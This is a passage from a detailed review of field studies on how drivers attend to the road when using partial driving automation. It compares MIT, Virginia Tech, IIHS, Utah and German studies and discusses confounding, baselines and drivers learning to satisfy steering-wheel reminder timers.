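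Software could do the job more cheaply, but it doesn't always work. Stapel, Happee and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the usage of supervised driving automation in naturalistic conditions*, tried to infer from head angle what Dutch drivers were attending to. The program was right only 69% of the time. That is a weak result, because drivers look ahead most of the time and a program that always chose "forward" would often be right. The researchers gave up on classifying attention and recommended eye tracking for future work.

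Coding rules can also change the results. Russell and colleagues counted a look at a mirror as on-road and a look at the instrument panel as off-road, although a Level 2 driver has to check the panel to see whether the system is still on. They also used 15-second clips, while an earlier Virginia Tech study used 6-second clips. A longer clip is more likely to catch a driver doing something else, so the share of clips with a secondary task means little outside that study. The comparison between driving with and without automation is more reliable, provided both sets of clips follow the same rules.

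### Tesla owners who always responded in time

MIT researchers have filmed Tesla owners since 2016 and later studied other systems, including Super Cruise. At one early stage, the Tesla group had only 34 volunteers in 22 cars, with some couples sharing a car, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Tesla Autopilot Most Often Used For Highway-Speed Driving, MIT Researchers Say*.

Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT reported the reassuring result in 2019, in *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*. Their drivers had covered 323,384 miles, according to *MIT Study*, a summary by Rei on the technology forum Slashdot. Autopilot was on for 34.8% of those miles, or about 112,500.

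The researchers wanted to know whether drivers kept up what they called functional vigilance, the ability to detect critical signals and to judge when to drive manually and when to supervise. They examined 18,928 moments at which Autopilot disengaged and found 8,729 "tricky situations" (Rei gives 8,682), which could in theory have led to a crash. Several people annotated each situation until they agreed on whether the driver had responded in time.

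They judged the response timely in every case. In Rei's breakdown, drivers anticipated and prevented the problem in 90.6% of the situations, reacted quickly in 4.5%, and did something else in 4.9%. A driver who takes over before a merging truck forces them to must have been watching the traffic, so this is evidence that drivers were supervising the system.

But the sample consists of disengagements, and a driver who misses a hazard may not disengage Autopilot. If Autopilot handles the hazard, or the other car moves away, the lapse never enters the sample. The method could catch a missed hazard mainly when it led to a late takeover or a crash, and the data contained no crashes.

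The tricky situations were also common, at about one per 13 Autopilot miles, so most of them must have been routine. The drivers' perfect record is therefore weaker evidence of how they would respond in rare emergencies. When an event never occurs in a series of independent trials, statisticians estimate a rough upper limit on its rate by dividing three by the number of trials. Here the limit is one late or missed response in about 2,900 tricky situations, or one every 37,500 Autopilot miles. The true limit is higher because all the responses came from a few dozen people and so are not independent.

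Edward Niedermeyer criticized MIT's choice of drivers in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*. MIT had recruited owners through flyers, social networks, online forums and word of mouth. He argued that enthusiasts, some of them Tesla shareholders, would be on their best behavior in a study of a product they wanted to succeed. Niedermeyer disclosed a personal quarrel with Fridman, but his objection is sound. The researchers acknowledged that their drivers were tech-savvy and that none were teenagers.

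They also suggested that Autopilot's flaws might have helped keep drivers alert, because owners had experimented with the system and learned where it failed. If so, the result may not hold for better software, which would fit Bainbridge's argument about reliable automation.

### Longer looks away with Autopilot on

Two years later, other members of the MIT program studied where Tesla drivers look. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) uses 290 occasions on which a driver switched Autopilot off on a highway for a non-critical reason. It compares the driver's glances while Autopilot was on to the same person's glances after the switch-off, while driving manually on the same road.

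Their statistical model has two parts. One estimates how long a glance at each place lasts, and the other estimates where the driver looks next. Both allow for differences between drivers. The researchers can combine them to simulate a realistic sequence of glances, which safety engineers could use as a reference.

Drivers looked away from the road for longer with Autopilot on. Most of their off-road glances went down or toward the center of the dashboard, and 22% of these lasted more than two seconds. ScienceAlert reported that the share was 4% with Autopilot off. Drivers also looked less often at the mirrors and side windows. Their on-road glances lasted about as long as in manual driving, so they did not make up for the extra time off the road with longer looks ahead.

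The researchers had to infer what drivers were doing from where they looked. Engadget's *Tesla drivers become 'inattentive' when using Autopilot, study finds* quotes them as saying that the downward and central glances "were presumably non-driving related." The cars were the Model S and Model X, according to Electrek, and both show speed and Autopilot status on a separate display behind the wheel. The researchers' inference is probably right, because a driver checking on the system had little reason to look at the central screen.

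In a second paper, *Visual attention and steering wheel control* (2021), Morando and colleagues followed 16 Tesla owners in free-flowing highway traffic. They coded glances and hand positions when drivers switched Autopilot on and while it ran steadily, as well as when they switched it off. With Autopilot on, the owners looked away more often and for longer, and drove with their hands off the wheel more often.

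Neither paper measured crashes, and the researchers were cautious about what long glances mean for safety. CleanTechnica's *MIT Study on Tesla Autopilot Users Highlights Eye Patterns* (2021) quotes their conclusion that nobody knows how much attention a driver with automation needs to match the safety of a conventional car. They added that whether looking off the road implies distraction depends on the driving situation.

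### How one program reached both results

The two MIT results are compatible, because the researchers asked different questions about different moments.

| | Fridman and colleagues | Morando and colleagues, glance model |
|---|---|---|
| Moments examined | 18,928 disengagements, of which 8,729 involved a tricky situation | 290 non-critical disengagements by the driver |
| Measure | Whether the driver responded in time | Where the driver looked, and for how long |
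| Comparison with manual driving | None | The period just after each disengagement |
| Result | Timely response in every tricky situation | 22% of down and center glances over two seconds, against 4% in manual driving |

A driver can look at the central screen for three seconds on an empty stretch of road, look up, notice a slow truck well ahead and take over in good time. Fridman and colleagues would record this as a timely response, and Morando and colleagues would record it as a long off-road glance. Drivers who choose when to look away can take many long glances and still handle nearly every problem. The danger is the rare hazard that appears just after they look down, and neither study was large enough to measure how often that happens.

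The 4% may also be unusually low for manual driving. Drivers usually switch Autopilot off for a reason, such as an exit or a slower car, and are likely to be paying close attention in the seconds that follow. They may also have been looking up more than usual just before the switch-off. These effects bias the comparison in opposite directions, and the 290 clips can't show which is stronger. The paper on the 16 owners supports the overall direction, because it found longer and more frequent glances away without relying only on disengagements. So do the Mercedes logs, in which drivers using the touchscreen took longer glances with Level 2 on.

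### Virginia Tech's borrowed cars

Russell and colleagues had a larger and more varied sample than MIT. They lent cars to 120 people from the Washington, D.C., area for four weeks each, from September 2016 to December 2017. They used two each of the Audi Q7, Infiniti Q50, Mercedes-Benz E350, Tesla Model S and Volvo XC90. Drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel in all of them. Participants drove 216,585 miles, including 70,384 with both automatic steering and ACC active.

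For each driver, coders examined up to 12 clips each with both functions on, with one on, and with neither on although both were available. All clips were recorded at more than about 40 mph on roads with visible lane markings, which kept city streets and parking lots from distorting the comparison with manual driving. The 1,295 clips with both functions on total 5.4 hours, roughly 0.5% of the driving done with both on.

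| | Neither function on | One on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips with a secondary task | 66.0% | 62.0% | 59.9% |
| Clips with a cognitive task | 39.0% | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Time with eyes off the road, in clips with a secondary task | 11.7% | 11.2% | 13.2% |

Drivers did slightly fewer secondary tasks with the automation on. After adjusting for road type, weather, traffic, age, gender and vehicle, Russell and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between automation use and secondary tasks. The p-value was 0.0506, just above the conventional cutoff of 0.05. If automation had no effect, differences at least this large would arise by chance about one time in 20.

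The decrease in cognitive tasks, which occupy the mind rather than the eyes or hands, is large enough to account for the whole difference. Secondary tasks took drivers' eyes off the road for slightly longer with both functions on, but this difference wasn't significant either. Combining the first and third rows shows that the time drivers spent looking away in clips with a secondary task was nearly the same share of all the sampled driving with neither function on (7.7%) as with both (7.9%).

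The study also included 449 takeover requests. In 331 of them (74%), the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel. The video confirms that many alerts go to drivers who are not neglecting the wheel, which could only be inferred from the Super Cruise logs.

In the other 118 cases, the driver's hands were off the wheel. In 83 of these, the driver put a hand back within five seconds, taking 1.8 seconds on average. Russell and colleagues looked closely at six of the remaining 35 and found drivers deliberately testing the system with their eyes on the road, often while explaining the feature to a passenger. This harmless explanation may not hold for the other 29.

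Russell and colleagues classed 19% of the clips with both functions on as improper use. In most of these, the driver was on an unsuitable road or it was raining. Drivers had both hands off the wheel in only 45 of the 1,295 clips. Coders saw no driver attach a weight to the wheel or otherwise trick the system.

Crashes and near-crashes were too rare for a useful comparison. There were 13 with both functions on and seven with neither on above 40 mph, or 0.18 and 0.16 per 1,000 miles.

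It is unclear how far these findings apply to today's owners. The researchers accepted only people aged 25 to 54 with good driving records who drove at least 60 miles every weekday. They trained each driver for about an hour and a half, longer than many dealers would, and phoned every week to ask about the automation. Some of the cars lacked true lane centering and steered only when they approached a lane marking. All of the cars needed frequent intervention, which gives a driver less opportunity to pick up a phone. Russell and colleagues pooled the results for all five models, so the reassuring average could hide a problem with the most capable of them.

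### Owners and borrowers

In later work at Virginia Tech, however, Sheila Klauer and colleagues found that drivers did more secondary tasks with Level 2 active than without it. Klauer had led the 2006 analysis behind the two-second threshold.

Whether drivers are more distracted with the systems on may depend on whether they own the car. *Understanding the Impact of Technology* (2019), a report by Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, compared video of people driving borrowed cars with video of people driving their own cars with similar systems. Owners were nearly twice as likely to drive distracted with the systems on as with them off, while borrowers were more likely to drive distracted with them off.

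Borrowers watch the automation carefully because it is new to them and the car is expensive and belongs to someone else. Owners have had months to learn that the automation usually works. Their result is more worrying, and it is a better guide to how people behave in daily use.

People who buy these systems may differ from those who volunteer to borrow them, so the comparison does not show that experience causes the distraction. Trials that follow the same drivers over time can separate the two explanations. In a month-long trial of Volvo's Pilot Assist, some drivers multitasked more as they grew comfortable with the system, while others were more distracted from the start, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*.

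### When drivers choose the easy miles

Like the Super Cruise owners, Virginia Tech's drivers preferred to use the automation in easy conditions. Their odds of using the functions were 2.1 times as high on limited-access interstates as on roads through business or industrial areas. The odds fell by about half in rain and by about a fifth when traffic restricted maneuvering.

Easy driving conditions also make people more likely to do other things, with or without automation. Suppose a driver handles a phone in 30% of clips on empty highways and 10% in heavy traffic, whether or not Level 2 is on. Researchers code 1,000 clips of each kind, and the driver is using Level 2 in 800 of the empty-highway clips and 200 of the heavy-traffic ones.

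Phone use would then appear in 260 of the 1,000 Level 2 clips (240 on empty highways and 20 in traffic) and 140 of the 1,000 manual clips (60 and 80). The odds ratio would be about 2.2, even though the automation had no effect. This apparent link is due to confounding, because road conditions influence both the use of automation and the use of the phone.

Researchers can adjust for the conditions they recorded, as Russell and colleagues did, but they may have missed others that matter, such as whether there was a car ahead. In *A Reference Model for Driver Attention in Automation*, Morando, Victor and Dozza (2019) used eye tracking from ordinary driving and found that glances depended closely on automation, light conditions and whether the driver was following another vehicle. According to Stapel and colleagues, automation reduced the share of time spent looking at the center of the road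 by 3%, while having a car ahead increased it by 4%. An analysis that ignored the car ahead could easily miss the effect of automation or exaggerate it.

Trip length is another confounder. On trips of more than two hours, Virginia Tech's drivers had at least one function on in 85% of clips, versus 71% on the shortest trips. They also did secondary tasks in more clips on the long trips (78% versus 61%), mostly because they talked to passengers more. The main statistical model did not include trip length. This confounding would make automation look worse, so adjusting for trip length might have moved the result further in the system's favor.

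Morando and colleagues avoided much of this in the glance model by comparing the same driver on the same road a few seconds apart. But both halves of the comparison come from a transition, which may not resemble the rest of the drive.

### A month without automation

In the Dutch study by Stapel and colleagues, participants first drove for a month without automation, then for two months using it as they wished. Because they had to drive even the easy stretches manually in the first month, their choices about when to use automation did not affect the manual baseline.

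The project gave instrumented cars to 20 drivers, but the researchers could tell when the automation was on only in the Teslas and BMWs, which left ten drivers to study. The eight who gave background details were all men, with an average age of 49. Once they could use Level 2, Tesla drivers had it on for 63% of their highway time and BMW drivers for 57%.

The software could not identify what drivers were looking at, so the researchers measured how widely drivers turned their heads from side to side. On highways, head movement with Level 2 on did not differ significantly from that in the first month, when all driving was manual, but it was significantly smaller than in manual driving during the later two months. Between the first month and the later two, the spread of head angles in manual driving rose from 13.5 to 15.7 degrees in the Teslas and from 9.5 to 10.2 degrees in the BMWs.

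This is probably because drivers, once they had a choice, used Level 2 on quiet stretches and drove manually on busy ones and when changing lanes, which requires looking around. A researcher with data from only the later two months would have concluded that Level 2 makes drivers look around less, but that effect disappears when the first month is used as the baseline. Most video studies of Level 2, including Virginia Tech's, have no such baseline month.

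Stapel and colleagues stress that ten people are too few to settle how automation affects attention. The manual month also came first for everyone, so a change of season or growing familiarity with the car could explain part of the shift. Head movement is an ambiguous measure too, because a driver who turns their head less may be concentrating on the road ahead, daydreaming or failing to check the mirrors. The study's lasting value is its warning about baselines, which applies equally to unfavorable and favorable findings on Level 2.

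### What looking at the road proves

A long glance at a phone shows that a driver would have missed any hazard that appeared during it, but a forward gaze shows only that the driver could have seen one. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports a test-track experiment in which 76 drivers supervised a car that drove itself very reliably until it failed to react to an object in its path. Twenty-one of them hit the object while looking straight at it. Coders working from video would have classed all 21 as attentive, but many had expected the car to deal with the object.

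That experiment used a more reliable system than the cars of its day, so 21 in 76 is not an estimate of the rate on ordinary roads. The drop in mirror glances among Tesla owners suggests a milder form of the problem. A driver who looks ahead but rarely checks the mirrors is less likely to know whether the next lane is free, which matters if swerving is the only way to avoid a crash.

Takeovers are better evidence of supervision, because a driver who acts without being told to must have noticed something. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, enlarged the ADAS-TO collection of takeovers to 16,446 clips from 364 drivers. They excluded turns, lane changes and stops at lights, and studied 6,206 takeovers in which the car continued in its lane or behind another vehicle. In 65.6% of the takeovers made by braking or steering, the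 driver began to brake or steer before the system disengaged.

The same clips show how little time drivers can have. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. Wang and Zhou calculated the time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to touch if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of these takeovers, it fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after they had taken over, because braking takes time to build up. A driver who begins such a takeover two seconds late, after a long look at the screen, starts with less time to collision, and that time then shrinks further.

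## How behavior changes over weeks of use

Familiarity may explain why owners seem more distracted than borrowers, and researchers can test this by following drivers new to the technology for several weeks. American researchers have run three such trials, one with Volvo's Pilot Assist, one with Tesla's Autopilot and one with a mix of brands. In each trial, some sign of inattention became more common over the weeks, but the findings differ on how much of that change the automation caused.

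### The first ten Volvo drivers

IIHS and MIT lent Volvo S90 sedans to Boston-area volunteers for four weeks each. The cars' Pilot Assist system monitored drivers only through steering-wheel torque. In the first analysis, *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) studied ten drivers. They found that the longer the drivers used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to take both hands off the wheel or manipulate a phone, compared with manual driving. With ACC alone, the drivers were no more disengaged than in manual driving. In the Mercedes logs, by contrast, most of the increase in long glances at the touchscreen appeared with ACC alone.

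Drivers in this trial were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month as at the beginning, according to the correction at the top of IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). The release originally reported what is still the trial's best-known figure, that drivers who had got used to Pilot Assist were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off as in manual driving. That figure needs correcting because the researchers later found errors in how they had coded the video and recoded all the S90 footage.

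That wording probably mixes up two comparisons. In a later analysis of the same ten drivers, the odds of hands-free driving with Pilot Assist in the last two weeks were 17.4 times the odds in manual driving, but 9.55 times the odds with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks. The 17 is most likely a comparison with manual driving, as the original 12 was.

### Three groups, three patterns

The later analysis, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), added 19 drivers and sorted all 29 into three groups by the version of Volvo's software they used. It covered 8,619.5 miles, or about 139 hours, of driving on limited-access roads at more than 25 mph. Coders looked for visual-manual activity, meaning tasks that occupy the eyes and hands, such as holding a phone, using the center screen, eating or grooming.

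In the table, each cell gives the figure for the first two weeks and then for the last two.

| | Group A (10 drivers) | Group B (10 drivers) | Group C (9 drivers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with visual-manual activity, manual driving | 12.1% → 16.8% | 12.8% → 9.6% | 15.2% → 18.7% |
| Time with visual-manual activity, Pilot Assist | 5.7% → 18.8% | 7.4% → 24.7% | 31.8% → 33.7% |
| Time with both hands off, Pilot Assist | 0.5% → 6.2% | 0.1% → 0.0% | 1.5% → 2.0% |
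| Hours with Pilot Assist on | 1.6 → 1.0 | 2.4 → 0.6 | 18.0 → 7.9 |

Drivers in groups A and B were at first more careful with Pilot Assist than without it, but less careful by the end. Drivers in group C had no cautious phase and, from the start, spent about a third of their time with Pilot Assist on activities other than driving, twice the share in manual driving.

The groups also differed in what they did while driving. Group A let go of the wheel and spent more time manipulating phones. Group B kept hold of the wheel and used electronics less, but the share of time it spent on eating, grooming and similar tasks rose from 1.1% to 24.0%. In group C, most of the activity involved phones and the car's own controls. These tasks are not equally dangerous, because it is much easier to watch the road while eating than while typing a message. The researchers did not code where drivers were looking.

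Behavior in manual driving changed too. In group A, the odds of visual-manual activity with Pilot Assist were 3.28 times as high in the last two weeks as in the first two, and the odds in manual driving were 1.39 times as high. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 2.4, the part of the change specific to Pilot Assist. The same calculation gives 5.0 for group B and 0.6 for group C, where the gap between assisted and manual driving narrowed because drivers became more distracted without the automation.

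### How little driving the figures rest on

Group A's odds ratio of 3.28 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.96 to 11.2, so the data are compatible with anything from no change to an elevenfold rise in the odds. The interval for group B's increase is 1.20 to 15.8. For hands-free driving in group A, the odds ratio is 9.55, with an interval of 2.73 to 33.4. The widest interval, for phone manipulation in group A, runs from 0.04 to 1,065, which is too wide to support any conclusion.

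The intervals are wide because the groups were small and hardly used the system. In the last two weeks, group A's ten drivers had Pilot Assist on for a combined one hour in the analyzed footage. They had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of that hour, which is less than four minutes, in about 20 episodes averaging 11 seconds. In the first two weeks, the figure was 0.5%, or about half a minute.

The video was coded once a second, but the data points are far from independent, since a driver who eats for a minute adds 60 of them with a single decision. Group B's last two weeks contain only 36 minutes with Pilot Assist on. Its episodes of eating, grooming and similar tasks averaged 22 seconds with a standard deviation of 59 seconds, so a few must have been very long, and those few could account for much of the 24%.

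Drivers also used Pilot Assist less in the last two weeks than in the first two. Reagan and colleagues note that some people tried it cautiously and then decided against it. When cautious drivers stop using the system, the average attentiveness of the remaining users falls even if none of them has become less attentive.

Group C supplied more than 80% of all the driving with Pilot Assist, so its figures are the most reliable, and they show no decline over the four weeks. However, a few heavy users may dominate the group's raw percentages. In the last two weeks, those percentages imply that the odds of visual-manual activity were 2.2 times as high with Pilot Assist as in manual driving. The statistical model, which accounts for repeated observations of the same person, estimates a ratio of 1.34, with an interval that includes 1.

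The groups' results could be consistent if familiarity is measured in hours of use rather than weeks. In the first two weeks, drivers in group C averaged two hours each with Pilot Assist in the analyzed footage, while drivers in group A averaged ten minutes. A typical driver in group C may have got through the cautious phase in a day or two, too quickly to show up in a comparison of two-week periods. In the published version of the study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) similarly suggest that heavy exposure to roads where the system performs well may have brought on distraction sooner.

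### Software updates in the middle of a trial

The researchers compared three versions of Pilot Assist, though they had not planned to. Volvo dealers updated the cars without being asked during routine maintenance in June 2017 and July 2018, and the paperwork gave little detail about what had changed. After the first update, a researcher who knew both cars drove a familiar 60-mile route and found that lane centering now stayed on almost continuously, including in tunnels and on curves where it used to drop out.

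The second update made the hands-on reminder more forceful. Drivers now saw an icon of two hands on a wheel, which turned from amber to red, and heard tones that repeated and then pulsed. Volvo told the researchers that the updates also let drivers steer more before lane centering switched off.

These updates could have opposite effects on behavior. Steering that rarely drops out gives drivers more opportunity to do other things and more reason to trust the car, while a louder reminder should get their hands back on the wheel sooner. Group C, which had both updates, had short hands-off episodes, averaging about four seconds, but also the most visual-manual activity.

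But group C differed from the others in more than software. Trainers had used Volvo's material to teach groups A and B mainly about the systems' limits. For group C, they emphasized the benefits and demonstrated the automation themselves before the participant drove. The recruitment criteria also changed, from a five-day commute with at least 30 minutes of highway each way to at least 100 highway miles a week. Group C drove about twice as much as either of the other groups. Nine people are too few to show which of these differences mattered.

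Tesla's over-the-air updates make the problem worse. The Model 3s in the IIHS and MIT study of Autopilot ran 12 software versions during data collection. Researchers can record the version numbers, but they cannot hold the software constant, and by the time they publish, customers are driving with a different version.

### Fourteen newcomers to Autopilot

That study, by Mueller and colleagues, followed 14 people who had never used Level 2 driver assistance. After 90 minutes of training, each had a 2020 Model 3 for a month. They drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot engaged and received 3,858 attention reminders, about one every three miles. Drivers ended 98% of the reminders during the first phase, when the car only showed a silent message and a flashing blue light on the center screen.

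| Week | Reminders that ended in the first phase, per 1,000 miles | Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

By the fourth week, first-phase reminders were 26% more frequent per mile than in the first, and escalations were 64% less frequent. Around the reminders, the share of time drivers spent on tasks unrelated to driving rose by nine percentage points, as did the share they spent looking down or over their shoulder. The share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 points. These shares cover only the reminders and the ten seconds before and after them, so they do not show how drivers behaved over whole trips.

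Mueller and colleagues report that people learned to respond faster, but this is true only in the sense that first-phase reminders got shorter, from about 3.5 seconds in week 1 to 3.1 in week 4. Drivers who had both hands off the wheel when a reminder began took about 2.8 seconds to put one back in both weeks. By week 4, they also took their hands off again about a second sooner after the reminder stopped than they had at the start of the month.

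The decline in lockouts comes mostly from one driver, who had 12 of the 16; three others had the remaining four. After some lockouts, drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on, in two cases within two seconds, so they may not have understood or even seen the lockout message.

### Learning the timer

In this version of Autopilot, the first reminder could last up to 15 seconds before the car made a sound. A driver new to the system who lets go of the wheel learns within a few drives that this reminder is silent, that nothing unpleasant follows for some seconds, and that a small tug on the wheel resets the timer. Because a lockout is a bigger nuisance than a blue light, the driver learns to respond just early enough to avoid the lockout. The study's title refers to these intervals as "windows of opportunity".

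So fewer escalations don't necessarily mean more attention. Suppose that in week 1 a driver types on a phone for 40 seconds, ignores the blue light and sets off the tones. In week 4, the same driver types for two minutes, pausing four times to nudge the wheel. The week 4 log has four short reminders and no escalation, which looks like an improvement, but the driver spent three times as long on the phone.

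Some early reminders went to drivers who already had a hand on the wheel, as Tesla asked, because a torque sensor can miss a resting hand. Drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of reminders in week 1, but only 43% in week 4. Combined with the weekly reminder rates, this suggests that reminders to drivers already touching the wheel fell from about 210 to 140 per 1,000 miles, while reminders to drivers with both hands off rose from about 50 to 190. Drivers had evidently learned to apply enough torque for the sensor to detect, but they were also letting go of the wheel much more often.

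The same caution applies to lockouts. In eight of the nine lockouts where the video showed the driver's hands, at least one hand was on the wheel when the first reminder began. Some early lockouts may have happened because drivers did not yet know that holding the wheel was not enough to prevent a lockout.

Drivers stopped two-thirds of the reminders by moving the steering wheel, occasionally with a knee, and another 14% by turning a scroll wheel on it. Neither action requires looking at the road. IIHS president David Harkey said that if a system teaches drivers that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds", drivers will do exactly that.

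The first-phase reminder drew drivers' eyes away from the road because it appeared on the center screen. Drivers looked at the road or mirrors 77% of the time before the reminder and 56% during it, while the share of time they looked at the screen rose from 12% to 32%. The reminder distracted drivers who were already watching traffic with a hand resting on the wheel.

The cars had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot did not use it for monitoring at the time. Tesla's current supervised system does, which should make it harder to silence the car's warnings while reading a phone. Tesla also now suspends use of the system for a week after five lockouts, which might well have stopped the driver who had 12. But the camera monitoring also runs on a timer, and drivers may learn how long they can look away before it reacts.

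### Commuters in Utah

The University of Utah's trial was longer, and its results were more favorable to drivers. In *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023), 30 people with no experience of Level 2 automation commuted in a borrowed Tesla, Volvo, Nissan or Cadillac for six to eight weeks. Before and after this period, the researchers tested each driver on a straight, busy interstate and a winding mountain interstate, with the automation on and off. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety funded the work.

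In the main test, a device taped to the driver's forearm vibrated every three to five seconds, and the driver pressed a button as soon as they felt it. Drivers respond more slowly when their minds are busier with driving. Parked drivers took 354 milliseconds on average, and people driving took about 450.

Drivers responded more slowly with the automation on. On the straight interstate, those new to Level 2 took 476 milliseconds to respond when using it and 431 in manual driving. Strayer and colleagues interpret the slower responses as a sign that drivers paid more attention to the road when the car was steering. If automation had made them complacent, it should have freed up their minds and sped up their responses. After the weeks of commuting, the gap had shrunk from 45 milliseconds to 20 on the interstate but had hardly changed on the mountain road, going from 48 to 45.

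With practice, drivers relaxed only on the easy road, and even there they responded no faster than in manual driving. A slow response shows that a driver's mind is occupied, but not whether it is occupied with traffic. A newcomer puzzling over the controls would also respond slowly. In addition, a researcher sat in the car throughout, which would discourage drivers from picking up a phone.

The researchers recorded brain activity at the same time with an electroencephalogram (EEG), using electrodes on the scalp. Theta activity over the front of the head increases with mental effort, and alpha activity toward the back decreases when a person is visually engaged. Neither differed significantly between automated and manual driving, or between the first session and the last. This is evidence against a large drop in alertness, but the EEG may have missed a small one, as it missed differences that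 the vibration task detected.

Cameras recorded drivers on their commutes with no researcher present. Drivers used the automation more than 70% of the time, but less in demanding conditions. System warnings became more frequent over the weeks, as they did with Autopilot, and Strayer and colleagues take this as a sign of more relaxed monitoring. Drivers also did more secondary tasks over time, but the increase was no steeper with the automation on than off.

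The Utah team had an unusually good baseline for that comparison because drivers had to leave the automation off for the whole commute on one randomly chosen day each week. Drivers texted more with the automation on than on stretches where they had chosen to drive manually, as most naturalistic studies report. But they did not text significantly more than on the days when they had to drive manually. Drivers had apparently picked easy stretches both for the automation and for using their phones. The Dutch study's month of manual driving revealed the same kind of confounding.

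Texting was also unusually rare in the first week and fairly steady after that, so part of the increase may have come from people getting used to a borrowed car and a camera. The pattern in manual driving in two of the three Volvo groups fits this explanation. But the Utah trial had only 30 drivers, so it could have missed a moderate effect of the automation itself.

In surveys during the trial, the same drivers said they kept monitoring the system but grew more comfortable letting their minds wander, a change that video would not have revealed.

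### Do drivers get used to the alerts?

Llaneras and colleagues found no habituation to alerts in their 14-month study of a pre-production system, meaning that drivers' responses did not weaken as the alerts were repeated. This is compatible with the rise in reminders among the Tesla and Utah drivers. The Autopilot newcomers needed reminding more often over time, but they put a hand back on the wheel as quickly in week 4 as in week 1. The pre-production system's drivers could also have needed more reminders over time.

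If drivers of the pre-production system did behave better over time, the sensor is the most likely reason. All of the Volvo and Tesla drivers in the IIHS and MIT trials, and all but one of the 30 drivers in Utah, had cars that monitored attention through the steering wheel. With a camera-based system such as Super Cruise, drivers must face the road to silence a reminder, so even a reluctant response restores some supervision. Llaneras and colleagues do not specify which sensor the pre-production system used, but if GM was involved, it may well have worked similarly.

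The alerts may also matter. Super Cruise's light bar is close to the driver's line of sight, and the system can escalate to vibration and sound, according to GM's *Hands-Free, Eyes On*. Autopilot's alert began as a silent message on a screen to one side. IIHS gave the Tesla Model 3's and Volvo S90's safeguards against misuse its lowest rating, poor, in *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*. The ratings apply only to the versions tested, but they suggest that the trials showing a decline used cars with weak safeguards.

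Another possible explanation is timing. Most of the change in the Autopilot trial came within the first two or three weeks. Over 14 months, drivers who learned the timer in the first few weeks would look stable for the remaining year. Camera monitoring may prevent this learning, or it may only shorten the intervals that drivers learn. To find out which, researchers would need to publish weekly figures for reminders per mile, starting with the first drive, for a car that tracks the driver's eyes.

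## Hands-free compared with hands-on driving

People disagree about how hands-free driving affects attention. Some argue that drivers look away from the road more when their hands are free. They can pick up a phone with both hands, and then need extra time to take hold of the wheel again in an emergency. Others argue that attention depends on the type of sensor monitoring the driver, and that the gaze camera in a hands-free car keeps drivers more attentive than a steering-wheel sensor does.

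Both views could be right, because a hands-free system usually drops the requirement to hold the wheel and also adds a camera that monitors the driver. Most studies compare the complete system with a hands-on car, so they can't separate the effects of the two changes.

### A German project for the car industry

fka's *Level 2 hands-off* (2023) compares the two packages in several ways. It is number 369 in the FAT research series of the German carmakers' association, the VDA. The engineering company fka carried out the work with RWTH Aachen University and the Technical University of Munich between August 2021 and November 2022.

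The VDA paid for the project, and experts from its member companies proposed the questions. German rules did not then permit hands-free Level 2 driving, and fka hoped the results would advance the regulatory discussion. The sponsor therefore had a clear interest in the favorable results that fka reported. fka concluded that hands-free drivers watched the road as much as hands-on drivers or more, and took no longer to intervene. It also found no more misuse, such as extra secondary tasks, when a camera monitored the driver's gaze.

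| Part of the project | Data | Hands-free compared with hands-on |
|---|---|---|
| Carmakers' existing field data | About 320 hours hands-free, 160 hands-on, 130 manual | Slightly more looking through the windshield |
| Road test near Munich | 60 drivers new to Level 2 | Slightly more time looking at the road, no difference in long off-road glances |
| Survey of US owners | 57 hands-free users, 55 hands-on users | No obvious difference in reported secondary tasks |
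| First simulator experiment | 60 drivers in three groups | Clearly more time looking at the road |

Three more simulator experiments dealt with confusion between driving modes, the timing of alerts and differences between groups of drivers.

The field data came from two confidential sources, and fka could publish only effects that appeared in both. Drivers looked through the windshield slightly more with a hands-free system than with a hands-on one or in manual driving. Traffic was probably lighter in the hands-free hours. fka counted 98 instances of a time to collision below five seconds with hands-free systems and 457 with hands-on systems, although the hands-free data covered twice as many hours. Drivers tend to look away more when the road is quiet, so lighter traffic should have made hands-free drivers look through the windshield less.

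### How a camera changes the glances

The simulator experiment shows most clearly how a camera could make hands-free drivers more attentive. Groups of 20 people drove either manually, with a hands-on system, or with a hands-free system, and could do up to 100 rounds of a visual task on a screen as they drove. The hands-on system first warned drivers after 15 seconds without a hand on the wheel, while the hands-free system first warned them after they had looked away for five seconds.

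| Average per driver | Manual | Hands-on | Hands-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time looking at the road | 33.6% | 13.9% | 23.8% |
| Long off-road glances | 345 | 264 | 430 |
| First-stage warnings | – | 2.5 | 129 |
| Tasks completed | 62 | 71 | 63 |

Hands-free drivers took many more long off-road glances than hands-on drivers, yet spent more time looking at the road. Hands-on drivers could look at a secondary task for as long as they liked if they kept a hand on the wheel, whereas the driver-monitoring camera interrupted hands-free drivers, who glanced up and then went back to the task. Dividing each group's time looking away by its number of long glances suggests that hands-on drivers' long glances lasted nearly twice as long.

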